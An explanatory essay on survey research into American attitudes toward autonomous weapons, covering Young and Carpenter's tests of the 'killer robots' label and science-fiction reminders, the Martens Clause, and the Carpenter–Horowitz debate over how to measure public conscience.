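# Young and Carpenter on Science Fiction and Attitudes to Killer Robots

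## The charge that films drive opposition to autonomous weapons

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin L. Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment in *International Studies Quarterly* that tested whether science fiction explains why many Americans oppose autonomous weapons. They concluded that it does not for most people. In a summary for Good Authority, a political science site, they wrote that calling the weapons "killer robots" had no significant effect on people's answers, and neither did reminding them of science fiction films, except among the heaviest viewers of the genre.

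### The weapons, the campaign and the law

A fully autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorts robotic weapons by the part a person plays. With a human "in the loop", the machine fires only on command. With a human "on the loop", it can fire by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes. Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its operator's supervision is so limited that it makes no practical difference. The SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea installed for testing along its northern border in 2010, did not meet the definition because it needed a human command to shoot, though it could detect people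 by heat and motion. Human Rights Watch said in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, though some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic wanted states to ban the weapons before anyone built them. Their case was mostly legal. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which they argued calls for human judgment in each case. An attacker must also tell combatants from civilians, which depends on reading people's intentions when fighters wear no uniform. They gave the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier might understand the scene, but a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running at it. They also doubted that anyone could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful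 killing by such a machine.

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations coordinated by Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for the ban. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a UN special rapporteur called for national moratoria on the weapons that May, and in November the 117 states that belong to the Convention on Conventional Weapons agreed to hold a meeting of experts about them.

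Public opinion entered the legal argument through the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed in 1899 to break a deadlock at the Hague Peace Conference. Under its 1977 wording, people not covered by any treaty provision are still protected by principles derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". No treaty dealt specifically with fully autonomous weapons, so campaigners argued that the clause applied and that polls could help show what the public conscience dictates. *Losing Humanity* already cites a survey for this purpose, which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours developing the weapons, helped to conduct. More than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life in war, but Arkin cautioned that, given the sample size, the result was more descriptive than quantitative.

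The legal force of the clause is disputed. *Heed the Call*, a 2018 Human Rights Watch report, sets out the main readings. Some lawyers take the clause as a reminder that customary law still binds states where no treaty applies. Others think it can make a weapon unlawful by itself, and the jurist Antonio Cassese treated it as a guide to interpreting doubtful rules. In 2015, the United States told other governments that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, but granted that humanity and public conscience were relevant to the ethical discussion.

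The same report cites opinion polls as evidence of public conscience but concedes that they are not enough, partly because the nature of the questions can influence the answers and partly because an answer need not reflect moral consideration. This is where films become a legal problem as well as a curiosity. If people object to autonomous weapons mainly because a film frightened them, a poll that records their objection is poor evidence of conscience. (Poor, but perhaps not worthless: a film can also be the place where somebody first thinks about a moral question.)

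### Scare tactics, or a silly name

The accusation is slightly older than the campaign. In a February post on the legal site Lawfare, *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots*, Wittes (2013) complained that the rhetoric in an email from Human Rights Watch was "quite extreme". Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch described the email as a fundraising appeal meant to build grass-roots support, and acknowledged that some of its phrases were imprecise.

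Gregory McNeal, a legal scholar who wrote for Forbes, did not think this settled the matter. Wittes (2013) reproduced his argument at length in *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"*. McNeal found the same language in Human Rights Watch's other output, including a video featuring its experts and an article by Steve Goose, the head of its arms division, who warned of killer robots' "march from science fiction to reality". He concluded that the email was not an aberration and that Human Rights Watch was "using scare tactics to simplify and amplify messages" about questions that are legally, morally and technically complex.

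McNeal's examples show that the name was a deliberate choice and that experts used it as freely as fundraisers did. They show less about the substance of the campaign's case. McNeal also objected to the email's scenario of a mother and her child, but the similar scene in *Losing Humanity* illustrates a real difficulty in the law of targeting. The extracts contain nothing about how the public reacted. Carpenter addressed this gap in a reply on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, arguing that the charge makes sense only if people feel more afraid when they hear "killer robots". A survey that Carpenter had just run with varied wording found almost no such difference. This answers the claim that the name manipulates people, but not the claim that campaigners meant to frighten them, since they could have tried and failed.

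Other critics explained the fear differently. IEEE Spectrum's *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots* objects that "killer" attributes a sinister motive to a machine that has only programming. On this view, the word misleads even someone who has never seen a robot film. Carpenter quotes the journalist Joshua Foust in Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013). Foust argued that American science fiction, from *The Terminator* to *Battlestar Galactica* and *The Matrix*, has taught audiences that machines acting without human input will be humanity's downfall. He argued that some people object to autonomous weapons for this reason.

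Carpenter replied with a list of armed robots that audiences love. Commander Data of *Star Trek* carries a sidearm and kills several people in one film, R2-D2 fights on the front lines, and the reprogrammed Terminator of the second film protects a child and then sacrifices itself. The list shows that Hollywood portrays lethal robots in more than one way, but not which portrayals viewers remember. Readers of the blog also pointed out that several of these heroes are good mainly because they fight bad robots.

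Some people who took the subject seriously worried instead that the name would make the danger seem childish. One reader told Carpenter that "killer robots" was comic-book language, which would help opponents belittle a grave issue. If the label inflated fear in some people but made the danger seem childish to others, the effects could partly cancel out in an average.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre raised a broader possibility in *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons. Struck by how much the Terminator films influence the debate, he wondered whether people would fear autonomous lethal machines at all if science fiction had not supplied the images first. ICDS's *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018), from an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the passage and goes further, claiming that science fiction has shaped public views more than most researchers realise. Its evidence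 is anecdotal, namely that the films keep coming up in press articles on military AI and in conversation. These mentions show that people have the films in mind, but people may be using them to illustrate a worry they would have had anyway.

Scharre's question is also harder to test than McNeal's charge because, although researchers can change a word in a questionnaire, they cannot find a comparable American public that grew up without *The Terminator*.

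### What the campaigners were doing with science fiction

Carpenter also studied the people McNeal had accused, interviewing leading advocates in depth and observing key campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). The study develops constitutive theories of popular culture, in which fiction matters because it supplies the shared ideas through which people understand an issue, whether or not it leads them to support or oppose anything.

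Two years earlier, in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter had described the campaigners as wary of science fiction from the start. When the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of concerned scientists and philosophers, first asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations declined because they feared that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood fears. Journalists had referred to *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* in stories about military robots since at least 2007. By the time the campaign began, its members could not avoid the comparison, and they adopted the term "killer robots" partly to deal with it at the outset. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, explained the logic with a line from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor".

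The campaigners then tried to avoid associations with the films. Their mascot was a friendly robot named David Wreckham, and their logo showed gears and crosshairs. In reports and in meetings with governments, they used the term "fully autonomous weapons". Carpenter observed that no campaigner invoked *Robocop* or *The Terminator* on the floor at the UN experts' meeting in Geneva in May 2014. Only advocates of the weapons brought up science fiction, because they wanted to portray the other side's arguments as hype.

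Carpenter's argument involves some special pleading. She blames news editors for most of the film references in headlines, but the bibliography of the 2016 study lists two 2014 pieces by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". They appeared on the websites of the campaign and of Human Rights Watch, where no outside editor chose the words. The campaigners used films to attract attention, though they kept them out of their legal arguments.

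The label seems to have been meant mainly to attract attention. Under the 2013 reply to McNeal, Carpenter told a reader that practitioners had always thought of the name more as a way to engage the media, and that it seemed to have worked. News organisations liked it. The Wall Street Journal, for example, ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" above a still from *Robocop*. But the press already covered the subject this way before the campaign existed, and a few headlines cannot show how much coverage the name added. Media coverage would in any case be weak evidence of an effect on public opinion, since people might read a lurid headline and keep the opinion they already had.

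### What Americans told YouGov in 2013

Most of the later dispute starts from the survey that Carpenter used against McNeal. The polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans two questions between 10 and 12 May 2013, a few weeks after the campaign's launch, and matched the sample on characteristics including age, race, education, party and military status. Carpenter gives the wording and a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*. YouGov first explained that humans pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop", and asked how respondents felt about the trend toward using these weapons in war. It then asked whether they supported a campaign for a global treaty.

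| Answer | Trend toward using the weapons | Campaign for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat opposed | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

Overall, 55% opposed the weapons and 26% favoured them, while 53% supported the campaign and 19% opposed it. About two in three of those with an opinion on the weapons were against them, and strong opponents of the weapons outnumbered strong supporters by nearly four to one. Opposition still fell short of a consensus, and more than a quarter of the sample had no view on the campaign.

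Opposition crossed party lines. Carpenter reported on Duck of Minerva that it was strongest on the far right and the far left, and higher among military personnel, veterans and their families than in the general public. Human Rights Watch later emphasized that 73% of active-duty troops were opposed. But a sample of 1,000 Americans contains very few active-duty troops, so another sample could easily have produced a quite different percentage.

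### Four ways in which a question can change its answers

Whether the 55% reflects a considered view depends on what would move it, and researchers distinguish several kinds of influence.

A *label effect* is a change in answers caused by giving the same thing a different name. In the first question of the 2013 survey, half the respondents read about "robotic weapons" and the other half about "lethal robots". If the second group had been clearly more hostile, the name would have been the cause. McNeal's charge, taken as a claim about the public, predicts a label effect.

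*Priming* means bringing a subject to mind before asking the question that matters. Young and Carpenter asked half of their respondents which science fiction films they had seen before asking about the weapons, and the other half afterwards. Scharre also wrote that science fiction had "primed" the public, but used the word much more loosely, to cover decades of exposure to films. A questionnaire can test the effect of a reminder from a minute earlier, which is different from the effect of such long exposure.

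*Framing* means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out over others. The second YouGov question described the proposed treaty as one "requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life". It could have described the same treaty as one that denies the military a weapon which might spare its soldiers. The first description is more favorable to the campaign. Every respondent read that description, so the survey cannot show how much the wording mattered. Many writers, including Young and Carpenter, also use "framing" for a simple change of name.

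An *information treatment* adds a factual premise to a survey question, for instance that the weapon makes fewer errors than a human soldier would. Carpenter's first question was a baseline question because it contained no such premise about how well the weapons perform. If people's answers shift when they read such a premise, they may be responding sensibly to a different weapon from the one they first imagined, rather than being swayed by a word. The political scientist Michael Horowitz later used such treatments to challenge the idea that baseline polls reveal a settled public conscience.

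## What Young and Carpenter tested and found

Young and Carpenter presented their experiment as a test of a broader idea from two other political scientists, J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, who had argued that films, series and novels give people "synthetic experiences" that train them to think in slightly different ways. On this account, someone who has often watched machines hunt people on screen might draw a little on that experience when asked about real weapons. Writing in Good Authority, Young and Carpenter complained that both sides of the killer robot debate assumed they knew how Americans react to such fiction, although there had been little research on it.

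They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans how they felt about autonomous weapons, and which of a list of hit films and television series they had seen. Several of the titles featured killer robots. Two things differed between respondents: the name for the weapons, and whether the film questions came before or after the weapons questions. It is easy to come away thinking that some respondents looked at pictures of the Terminator, partly because the authors write about the effects of "killer robot images". But they describe only changes of wording and order, and no pictures. (They also write at one point as if the order of the questions let them test the label, which only a change of wording could do.)

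| What differed | Assigned by the researchers? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| The name "killer robots" | Yes | No significant effect |
| Film questions before or after | Yes | No significant overall effect |
| Science fiction viewing | No | Heavy viewers more opposed |
| Viewing combined with the reminder | Only the reminder | Heavy viewers more opposed still |

In the summary, Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans "strong" but give no coefficients, and they do not list the films or say how many a person had to have seen to count as a heavy viewer.

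### Two words in a questionnaire

Carpenter published the exact wording of the 2013 YouGov survey, which shows how narrow a test of labels can be. Every respondent first read an introduction that used the term "robotic weapons". Half then said how they felt about using "completely autonomous robotic weapons" in war, and the other half about using "completely autonomous lethal robots". The phrase "killer robots" appeared only in the second question, where half the sample read about "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and half about "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Carpenter's introductory note describes both questions as switching between "killer robot" and "fully autonomous weapons", which is wrong for the first.

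The question about the weapons compared two fairly similar names, neither of which was the one critics objected to. Even the people who got "lethal robots" had read "robotic weapons" one sentence earlier. The second question used the disputed name, but it measured support for a campaign. Its two versions also differed in more than the label. In one, people read that the campaigners want a ban, and in the other they read only the campaign's title.

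Both versions of the first question described a weapon with no human in the loop. That was the right design for isolating the name's effect, but it means Carpenter measured what the name adds to a description that is already frightening. Someone who reads "killer robots" in a headline, without an explanation, has to imagine the weapon, and may well imagine a metal skeleton with a rifle. The survey did not measure the name's effect on that reader.

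### How large an effect could the survey miss?

Carpenter reported in Duck of Minerva that the small differences between wordings fell within the margin of error, and concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots are scary, whatever they are called. But the published margin of 3.6 percentage points applies to a percentage of all 1,000 respondents, and a comparison between two halves of the sample is much less precise.

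The margin grows as the sample shrinks, in proportion to the square root. Each half of 500 people therefore has a margin of about 3.6 × √2, or 5.1 points. The difference between the halves carries the uncertainty of both, which multiplies the margin by √2 again:

3.6 × √2 × √2 = 7.2 points

A gap between the two wordings had to exceed about 7 points before anyone could confidently tell it from chance. Suppose that "lethal robots" really did raise opposition by 5 points. A survey of this size would have produced a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. For the chance of detection to reach 80%, the true effect would have had to be about 10 points. (This treats the answers as a simple split between opposed and not opposed. An analysis that uses the whole scale, or adjusts for things like party and education, can do somewhat better.)

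Even if the study missed a small effect, that would give little support to the charge of scaremongering. Only half the sample read "lethal robots", so even a 7-point effect would account for just 3.5 points of the 55% who opposed the weapons. Without it, opponents would still have outnumbered supporters by a wide margin. The result does not rule out a modest label effect, but it is good evidence that the choice between these two names did not create the majority against the weapons.

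It is less clear how much the 2018 result adds. Young and Carpenter write that they found the same thing as an "earlier exploratory analysis", and that it held up when they used statistical techniques to look for other factors. But this may not be a replication, because they do not say in the summary whether their 1,000 Americans were a new sample or the same 1,000 whom YouGov questioned in 2013. The sample could be the same, since Carpenter had described the 2013 label test as part of a new project on popular culture and security norms. If so, the later work is a more careful analysis of the same answers, and any fluke in them would appear in both analyses.

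### Reminders and viewing habits

Varying the order of the film questions tested whether opposition depends on having the films freshly in mind. If many people objected to autonomous weapons only when reminded of *The Terminator*, those who had just gone through a list of science fiction titles should have been more hostile. Any such difference was too small to reach statistical significance. With two groups of about 500, the same arithmetic suggests that this test too could have missed an effect of several points.

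A list of titles is also a weak reminder, and perhaps a redundant one, because a question about machines that choose whom to kill may bring the Terminator to mind by itself. If so, the people who saw the film list after the question had already been reminded, and the study compared people who had one reminder with people who had two.

Young and Carpenter found that attitudes differed with science fiction viewing, but their design is weakest at ruling out other explanations for this result. They could assign people to a question order, but they couldn't control who had grown up watching shows like *Battlestar Galactica*. People who choose to watch science fiction may differ from others in ways that affect their views on weapons. Carpenter reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* that, in the 2013 survey, men were slightly more likely than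 women to oppose autonomous weapons, and opposition was concentrated among the highly educated and the well-informed. If those groups also watch more science fiction, heavy viewers would be more opposed even if the films had taught them nothing. Statistical adjustment can account for differences that a survey measures, such as education, but not for unmeasured ones, such as a long-standing interest in what machines might do. Causation could also run the other way, if people who already worry about intelligent machines seek out stories about them.

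A high count of titles may also indicate a keen fan more than someone who has seen many frightening messages. The list went beyond films about killer robots, and, as Carpenter pointed out in Duck of Minerva in 2013, many of the genre's armed robots are heroes. In other surveys of Americans, people who watch more science fiction tend to be more favourable to artificial intelligence, gene editing and even uploading human minds to computers, so it is unlikely that heavy viewers simply dislike new technology. Perhaps films about armed machines teach a specific lesson about them, or perhaps fans have just spent more time than other people thinking about how such machines could go wrong.

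The combined result is more reliable in one respect, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. Any difference between heavy viewers who got the film questions first and those who got them last can therefore be attributed to the reminder. It is unclear why heavy viewers responded to it. A fan who recognises fifteen titles gets a much stronger reminder than someone who recognises one, so the questionnaire itself may partly explain their response.

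The reminder could have a strong effect on fans without a detectable effect in the whole sample. If, for illustration, a fifth of the sample were heavy viewers and the reminder raised opposition by 20 points among them alone, opposition in the whole sample would rise by only 4 points, too little for the overall test to detect reliably. But with about 100 heavy viewers in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly 16 points. Only a large estimate can reach significance with so few people, and such estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect.

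### Nobody has missed the Terminator

Comparing heavy viewers of science fiction with light ones can't show its full influence if the light viewers have been influenced too. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) give good reason to doubt that anyone has escaped that influence. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them in technical subjects, about the future of AI and robots. Only 15 said they liked science fiction, yet 50 brought it up without prompting. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Some had picked up the idea of a robot takeover from friends or from jokes on the internet.

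The interviewers had asked these students to imagine very good and very bad futures, which probably drew out more films than a question about weapons policy would. The 60 Hungarian students also do not represent the American public. But the point about second-hand exposure still applies, since an American who has seen none of the films on a list has still encountered the same jokes and headlines. Young and Carpenter's comparison measures how attitudes differ with additional viewing. If the first encounter with the idea of a murderous machine has most of the effect, heavy and light viewers will have similar attitudes however large that effect was, because nearly everyone has had that encounter. The experiment therefore cannot settle Scharre's question about whether people would fear these weapons if science fiction had never existed.

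Most of the students thought the stories in films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and only two of the 60 considered them highly realistic. A few had reacted against the gloom and become more positive about AI, so even pervasive exposure doesn't necessarily push everyone in the same direction.

### The reasons people wrote down

Respondents also explained their answers in their own words. After a first pass through about half the comments from the 2013 survey, Carpenter reported in openDemocracy that opponents most often doubted that a machine could match human judgment of a situation. Many others stressed accountability, empathy or the risk of error, and a significant number called the idea frightening or repulsive. "Humans are the moral check on military actions," wrote one respondent on active duty. A former service member argued that a person could see that supposed enemy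 fighters were children, but a machine would not. Carpenter called the underlying attitude "human nationalism", a feeling, "whether rational or not", that only humans should perform certain acts.

Carpenter re-examined the comments in 2014 and found that people who favoured autonomous weapons mostly wanted to protect American troops or national security. Almost nobody suggested that the weapons might commit fewer war crimes, although some experts who favour them make that argument.

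The comments that Carpenter quoted contain only one clear reference to a film, from a respondent who had answered "not sure" and wrote, "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." The respondent seems to use the film to illustrate a worry about malfunction that they had already stated. Young and Carpenter likewise found that only a few people cited science fiction as a reason to fear the weapons, and suggested that this was because serious fans are a small part of the population.

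These comments are the best evidence that people object to something real about the weapons, but people are often poor judges of what shaped their opinions. Eight of the students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them referred to it anyway. A coder also has to decide what counts as science fiction. Carpenter later wrote in Duck of Minerva that opponents cited moral principles "alongside some pragmatic dystopian fears". A fear of machines running out of control can come from a film the person doesn't mention, or equally from owning a computer.

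Young and Carpenter inferred that American opposition owes more to "legitimate fears over the weapons themselves" than to activists' language. There is good evidence that frightening language is not the main cause, because changing it made no visible difference. But this does not show that the opposition comes from fear of the weapons themselves. It could also come from decades of films, distrust of the military or a dislike of new weapons in general, and the 2013 survey had no questions about other weapons for comparison. The written reasons make Young and Carpenter's explanation the most plausible of these, but the experiment did not test it directly. Nor can a survey establish whether the fears are "legitimate", which is a moral and technical judgment.

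"The weapons themselves" also covers two different objections, that a machine should never decide to kill and that this machine would kill the wrong people. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, measures the objection on principle separately, using statements such as that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable and leaving out concerns about civilian harm or effectiveness. Better engineering could answer the second objection but not the first. In the experiment described in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Americans' attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone they believed the weapons to be.

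### When people actually watch the film

Asking people what they have seen is a poor substitute for showing them something. The political scientists Calvert W. Jones and Celia Paris ran three experiments in which they assigned some participants to dystopian fiction and others to something else. The participants were 272 adults recruited online and more than 700 people of college age. Jones and Paris described the results in Good Authority.

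In the first experiment, some participants read a short passage from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, novels in which young people rebel against a cruel elite, and then watched scenes from the film version. Compared with a group that saw nothing, they were about eight points more willing to say that violent protest or rebellion could be justified. Jones and Paris wondered whether any violence on screen would do the same, so in the second experiment they showed another group violent scenes from the *Fast and the Furious* films. These scenes had no significant effect. In the third experiment, they used real news reports and footage of the Thai government's clashes with protesters. The news had little effect, while the dystopian story again raised support for rebellion by seven or eight points.

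A single short exposure to fiction can therefore change answers to a serious moral question, and the story seems to matter more than the violence. This rules out the broad claim that popular culture has no power over political attitudes, which Young and Carpenter come close to making when they write that films may not have much of an impact on foreign policy attitudes. But the result does not apply straightforwardly to autonomous weapons, because *The Hunger Games* is about whether to rebel, and Jones and Paris asked about rebellion. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), they also found no support for the common belief that such stories make people distrust politics, so one cannot predict a story's effect from how gloomy it is.

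In *Meaning Through Fiction*, the psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues report an experiment that comes closer to the subject because it involved a robot, though a friendly one. They assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length science fiction films. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief and the service robot that looks after him, while *Safety Not Guaranteed* has nothing to do with robots. Students who saw the robot film had a much clearer idea afterwards of what such a machine could do for elderly people, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference remained two weeks later.

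The students' willingness to use such a robot barely changed. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.16 points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds. Appel and colleagues did find an indirect path, in which students with a clearer idea of the robot tended to feel that it fitted their values, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. But Appel and colleagues randomized only the choice of film, so the later links are correlations, and a student who already liked the idea of a care robot might also have found it easier to picture.

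A film can give people a picture of an unfamiliar machine without settling whether they want it, which is a useful lesson for the debate over autonomous weapons. Appel and colleagues warned that a story about technology as the dangerous product of human hubris might have a more negative effect. To test that for autonomous weapons, researchers would have to assign some people to watch a film like *The Terminator* and then ask everyone the same questions about the weapons.

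## Carpenter and Horowitz on how to measure public opinion

Americans gave almost the same answers whatever the weapons were called. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, varied the facts in the question instead of the name, and found that opposition weakened when people read that the weapons would be useful. He published the experiment in *Research & Politics* in early 2016, and by March he and Carpenter were arguing on the blog Duck of Minerva about whether it was relevant to the public conscience.

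### The same question with reasons attached

Horowitz ran two related surveys in 2015. Jason Millar, who teaches robot ethics, and the roboticist AJung Moon quote some of the wording in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, a critique of polls on military robots. The baseline version described the weapons much as Carpenter's survey had and asked whether people approved of the United States developing them.

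Other respondents in the first experiment read the same description plus one of four scenarios. The weapons were used either to protect US personnel or to attack, and they performed either better than the alternatives or no better. In the most favourable scenario, they guarded American ships and bases more effectively than anything else could. Horowitz could therefore separate the appeal of protecting troops from the appeal of a weapon that works well.

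Horowitz reported that support rose significantly when he presented the weapons in a positive light. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he described a similar effect in a 2018 lecture, telling students that moral qualms "go away" when people learn that America's adversaries are developing the weapons. This overstates the effect, since people can keep their qualms and still decide that falling behind a rival would be worse.

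Without a scenario, opponents outnumbered supporters, as they had in Carpenter's survey.

| | Carpenter, 2013 | Horowitz, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The trend toward using the weapons in war | The United States developing the weapons |
| Sample | 1,000 people, matched to the population | Convenience sample |
| Opposed | 55% | 48% |
| In favour | 26% | 38% |
| Not sure | 18% | 15% |

A convenience sample consists of people who are easy to recruit, so it may not resemble the country's population. Horowitz argued that the similar baselines should increase confidence in his experiment. Both baselines show more opponents than supporters, but the opponents' lead shrinks from 29 points to 10. This difference may come from the sample or from the question, because someone can approve of developing a weapon as a deterrent without wanting any army to use it.

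### Leading questions or likely arguments

Carpenter's first objection, in a post on Duck of Minerva, was that researchers cannot find out what people think by first telling them what to assume. She cited Sarah Kreps's research, which showed that drone polls had inflated support by assuming the strikes were legal and effective. When Kreps dropped those assumptions, support fell, and it fell further when the questions allowed for civilian casualties. Carpenter added that if she had described autonomous weapons turning on their masters, Horowitz "would have been the first to cry foul".

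Horowitz replied that his baseline question measured people's starting opinion. He used the scenarios to find out how arguments politicians are likely to make would affect that opinion. Most people know little about foreign policy and take their cues from governments, campaigners and other elites, so an opinion formed without those influences may not last long in a real debate.

This answers the objection as Carpenter first put it. To learn how a premise affects people's answers, a researcher has to give it to some people and not to others. Carpenter accepted this in a comment under Horowitz's reply, where she said she had nothing against survey experiments as such. She disagreed with the conclusion he drew from this one.

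Horowitz also doubted that the public had much of an opinion to begin with. When an interviewer asks about something people have never considered, many make up an answer on the spot. Citing the political scientist John Zaller, Horowitz suggested that opinions on autonomous weapons may be "non-attitudes" of this kind. On this view, people answer a plain question with an instinctive reaction, and more of them may have been unsure than the 15% who said so.

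That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the improvised answers lean so heavily one way. If people had been answering more or less at random in 2013, strong opponents would not have outnumbered strong supporters by nearly four to one. Something in the description puts people off, even if they have barely thought about it. Non-attitudes are as much a problem for Horowitz's scenarios as for Carpenter's plain question, because someone with no settled view can approve of the weapons after reading that they protect sailors without having formed one.

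### Benefits without harms

Carpenter also complained that Horowitz had tested only advantages. Her respondents had already named concerns, including civilian deaths, malfunctions and a greater likelihood of war, and he could have built scenarios from those.

Horowitz pointed out that he had told some people the weapons were no more effective than the alternatives. But this only removed one argument for the weapons, and in one of those two versions they still protected American troops. He admitted that he had included no version in which the weapons were plainly worse, and strongly suspected that one would increase opposition. He had left it out because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to see how far the opposition extended. It would have been remarkable if even the best case for the weapons had won nobody over.

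This is a sensible way to test whether opposition is unconditional, and Horowitz found that it isn't. But his scenarios, which he defended as realistic political arguments, presented only one side. They are therefore a poor guide to where opinion would settle after a public debate, in which people would hear both sides.

Carpenter cited research on nuclear weapons to show how much harms can matter. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, whose experiments had inspired Horowitz, found that Americans became more willing to use nuclear weapons when this offered an advantage. Carpenter wrote that they had not bothered to measure the effect of civilian deaths, and that Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein had since found a large one. A reader corrected her, because Press and his colleagues had tested civilian deaths too. In one version, they told people that a nuclear strike was twice as likely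 as a conventional one to destroy a laboratory in Syria, but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Even so, 39% preferred the nuclear strike and 52% were willing to approve it. Adding harms to Horowitz's scenarios would probably have raised opposition, but this example gives little reason to assume that an overwhelming majority would have been opposed.

### What counts as conscience

Carpenter would have objected even to a perfectly balanced set of scenarios, because the Martens Clause appeals to conscience, which she takes to mean what people think is right rather than what they will accept because it is useful. She compared the weapons to torture. Some Americans came to support torture when asked ticking-bomb questions, but Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and their collaborators found that a majority opposed it throughout the Bush years. Carpenter thought people's own explanations were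 a better guide to conscience than their reactions to hypotheticals. In her survey, opponents tended to cite moral principles, while most supporters wanted to protect American forces.

Carpenter was blunter in a comment under Horowitz's reply. She argued that the laws of war require commanders to weigh military necessity against humanity, and that Horowitz had given people only military necessity to consider. She said he had in effect asked them to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions".

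In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a longer version of his reply, Horowitz answered that nothing in the clause limits conscience to the kind of beliefs Carpenter had in mind. Weighing costs and benefits can itself be a way of deciding what is right, unless one reads the clause as a Kantian rule against judging actions by their consequences. He also warned that moral attitudes are often unconscious, so people may explain them badly.

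Carpenter separates morality from self-interest too neatly. She treats the wish to protect American soldiers as self-interest, but most of her respondents were not soldiers, and wanting other people to survive a war is a moral motive. (She noted in Good Authority that the few active-duty personnel in her survey did not share this argument for the weapons.) Wanting to protect only one side's soldiers is not impartial, however, and it is reasonable to expect some impartiality from a conscience that is supposed to protect people on every side of a war.

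Horowitz later studied moral conviction directly with Sarah Maxey, using two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an academic survey of Americans. They sorted people by whether they held their view as a moral conviction and whether they cared about the weapons' inherent character or the results of using them. In an early draft, *Morally Opposed?* (2020), they suggested that attitudes might reflect uncertainty about effectiveness as much as moral qualms. In the published version, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that moral conviction was common, which fits Carpenter's account, but also that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Someone may sincerely believe the weapons are wrong because they would kill more civilians, then reconsider on learning that they would kill fewer.

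Carpenter ended her argument by writing that 50% of Horowitz's respondents remained strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. This is hard to reconcile with the baseline she quoted a few lines later, in which only 48% were opposed at all, strongly or otherwise. If half the sample was strongly opposed after reading those claims, the claims must have increased opposition, but Horowitz reported that they increased support. Carpenter may have been counting something else, such as a share of the opponents, so the baseline figures are safer to use.

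### Does a changeable opinion still count?

By the end of the exchange, Carpenter and Horowitz agreed on most of the facts. More Americans oppose the weapons than favour them when the question contains no premise, and adding one can shift the balance. Horowitz also said that his article took no side on a ban. They continued to disagree about his conclusion that it was too early to say the weapons violate the Martens Clause because the public opposes them. He reasoned that opinion could still change, and that anyone who claims to speak for humanity's conscience should have to meet a high standard. Carpenter granted that it might be too early, since both had surveyed only Americans and polls are a crude measure, but she denied that his scenarios were a reason to think so.

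Shifts in public opinion are, by themselves, a weak argument against the campaigners. Answers about torture and many other policies also change with the premises people are given, so if no changeable opinion could count as conscience, the public conscience would hardly ever forbid anything. It matters more which premise changes people's minds. People who drop their objection on learning that a weapon spares civilians were objecting to a harm that better engineering might remove, which somewhat weakens the case for a permanent ban. But those who drop it because American troops would benefit may still think the weapon is wrong and want it anyway, and legal rules are meant to hold in that situation. Horowitz's scenarios offered the second kind of reason, so his results are good evidence that opposition is not absolute, but much weaker evidence about whether it is moral.

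### Phased cyclotrons

Horowitz also objected that plain questions mix up views on autonomy with views on weapons. Someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones, and their answer will look like opposition to autonomy. He worried that people given no scenario would imagine *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

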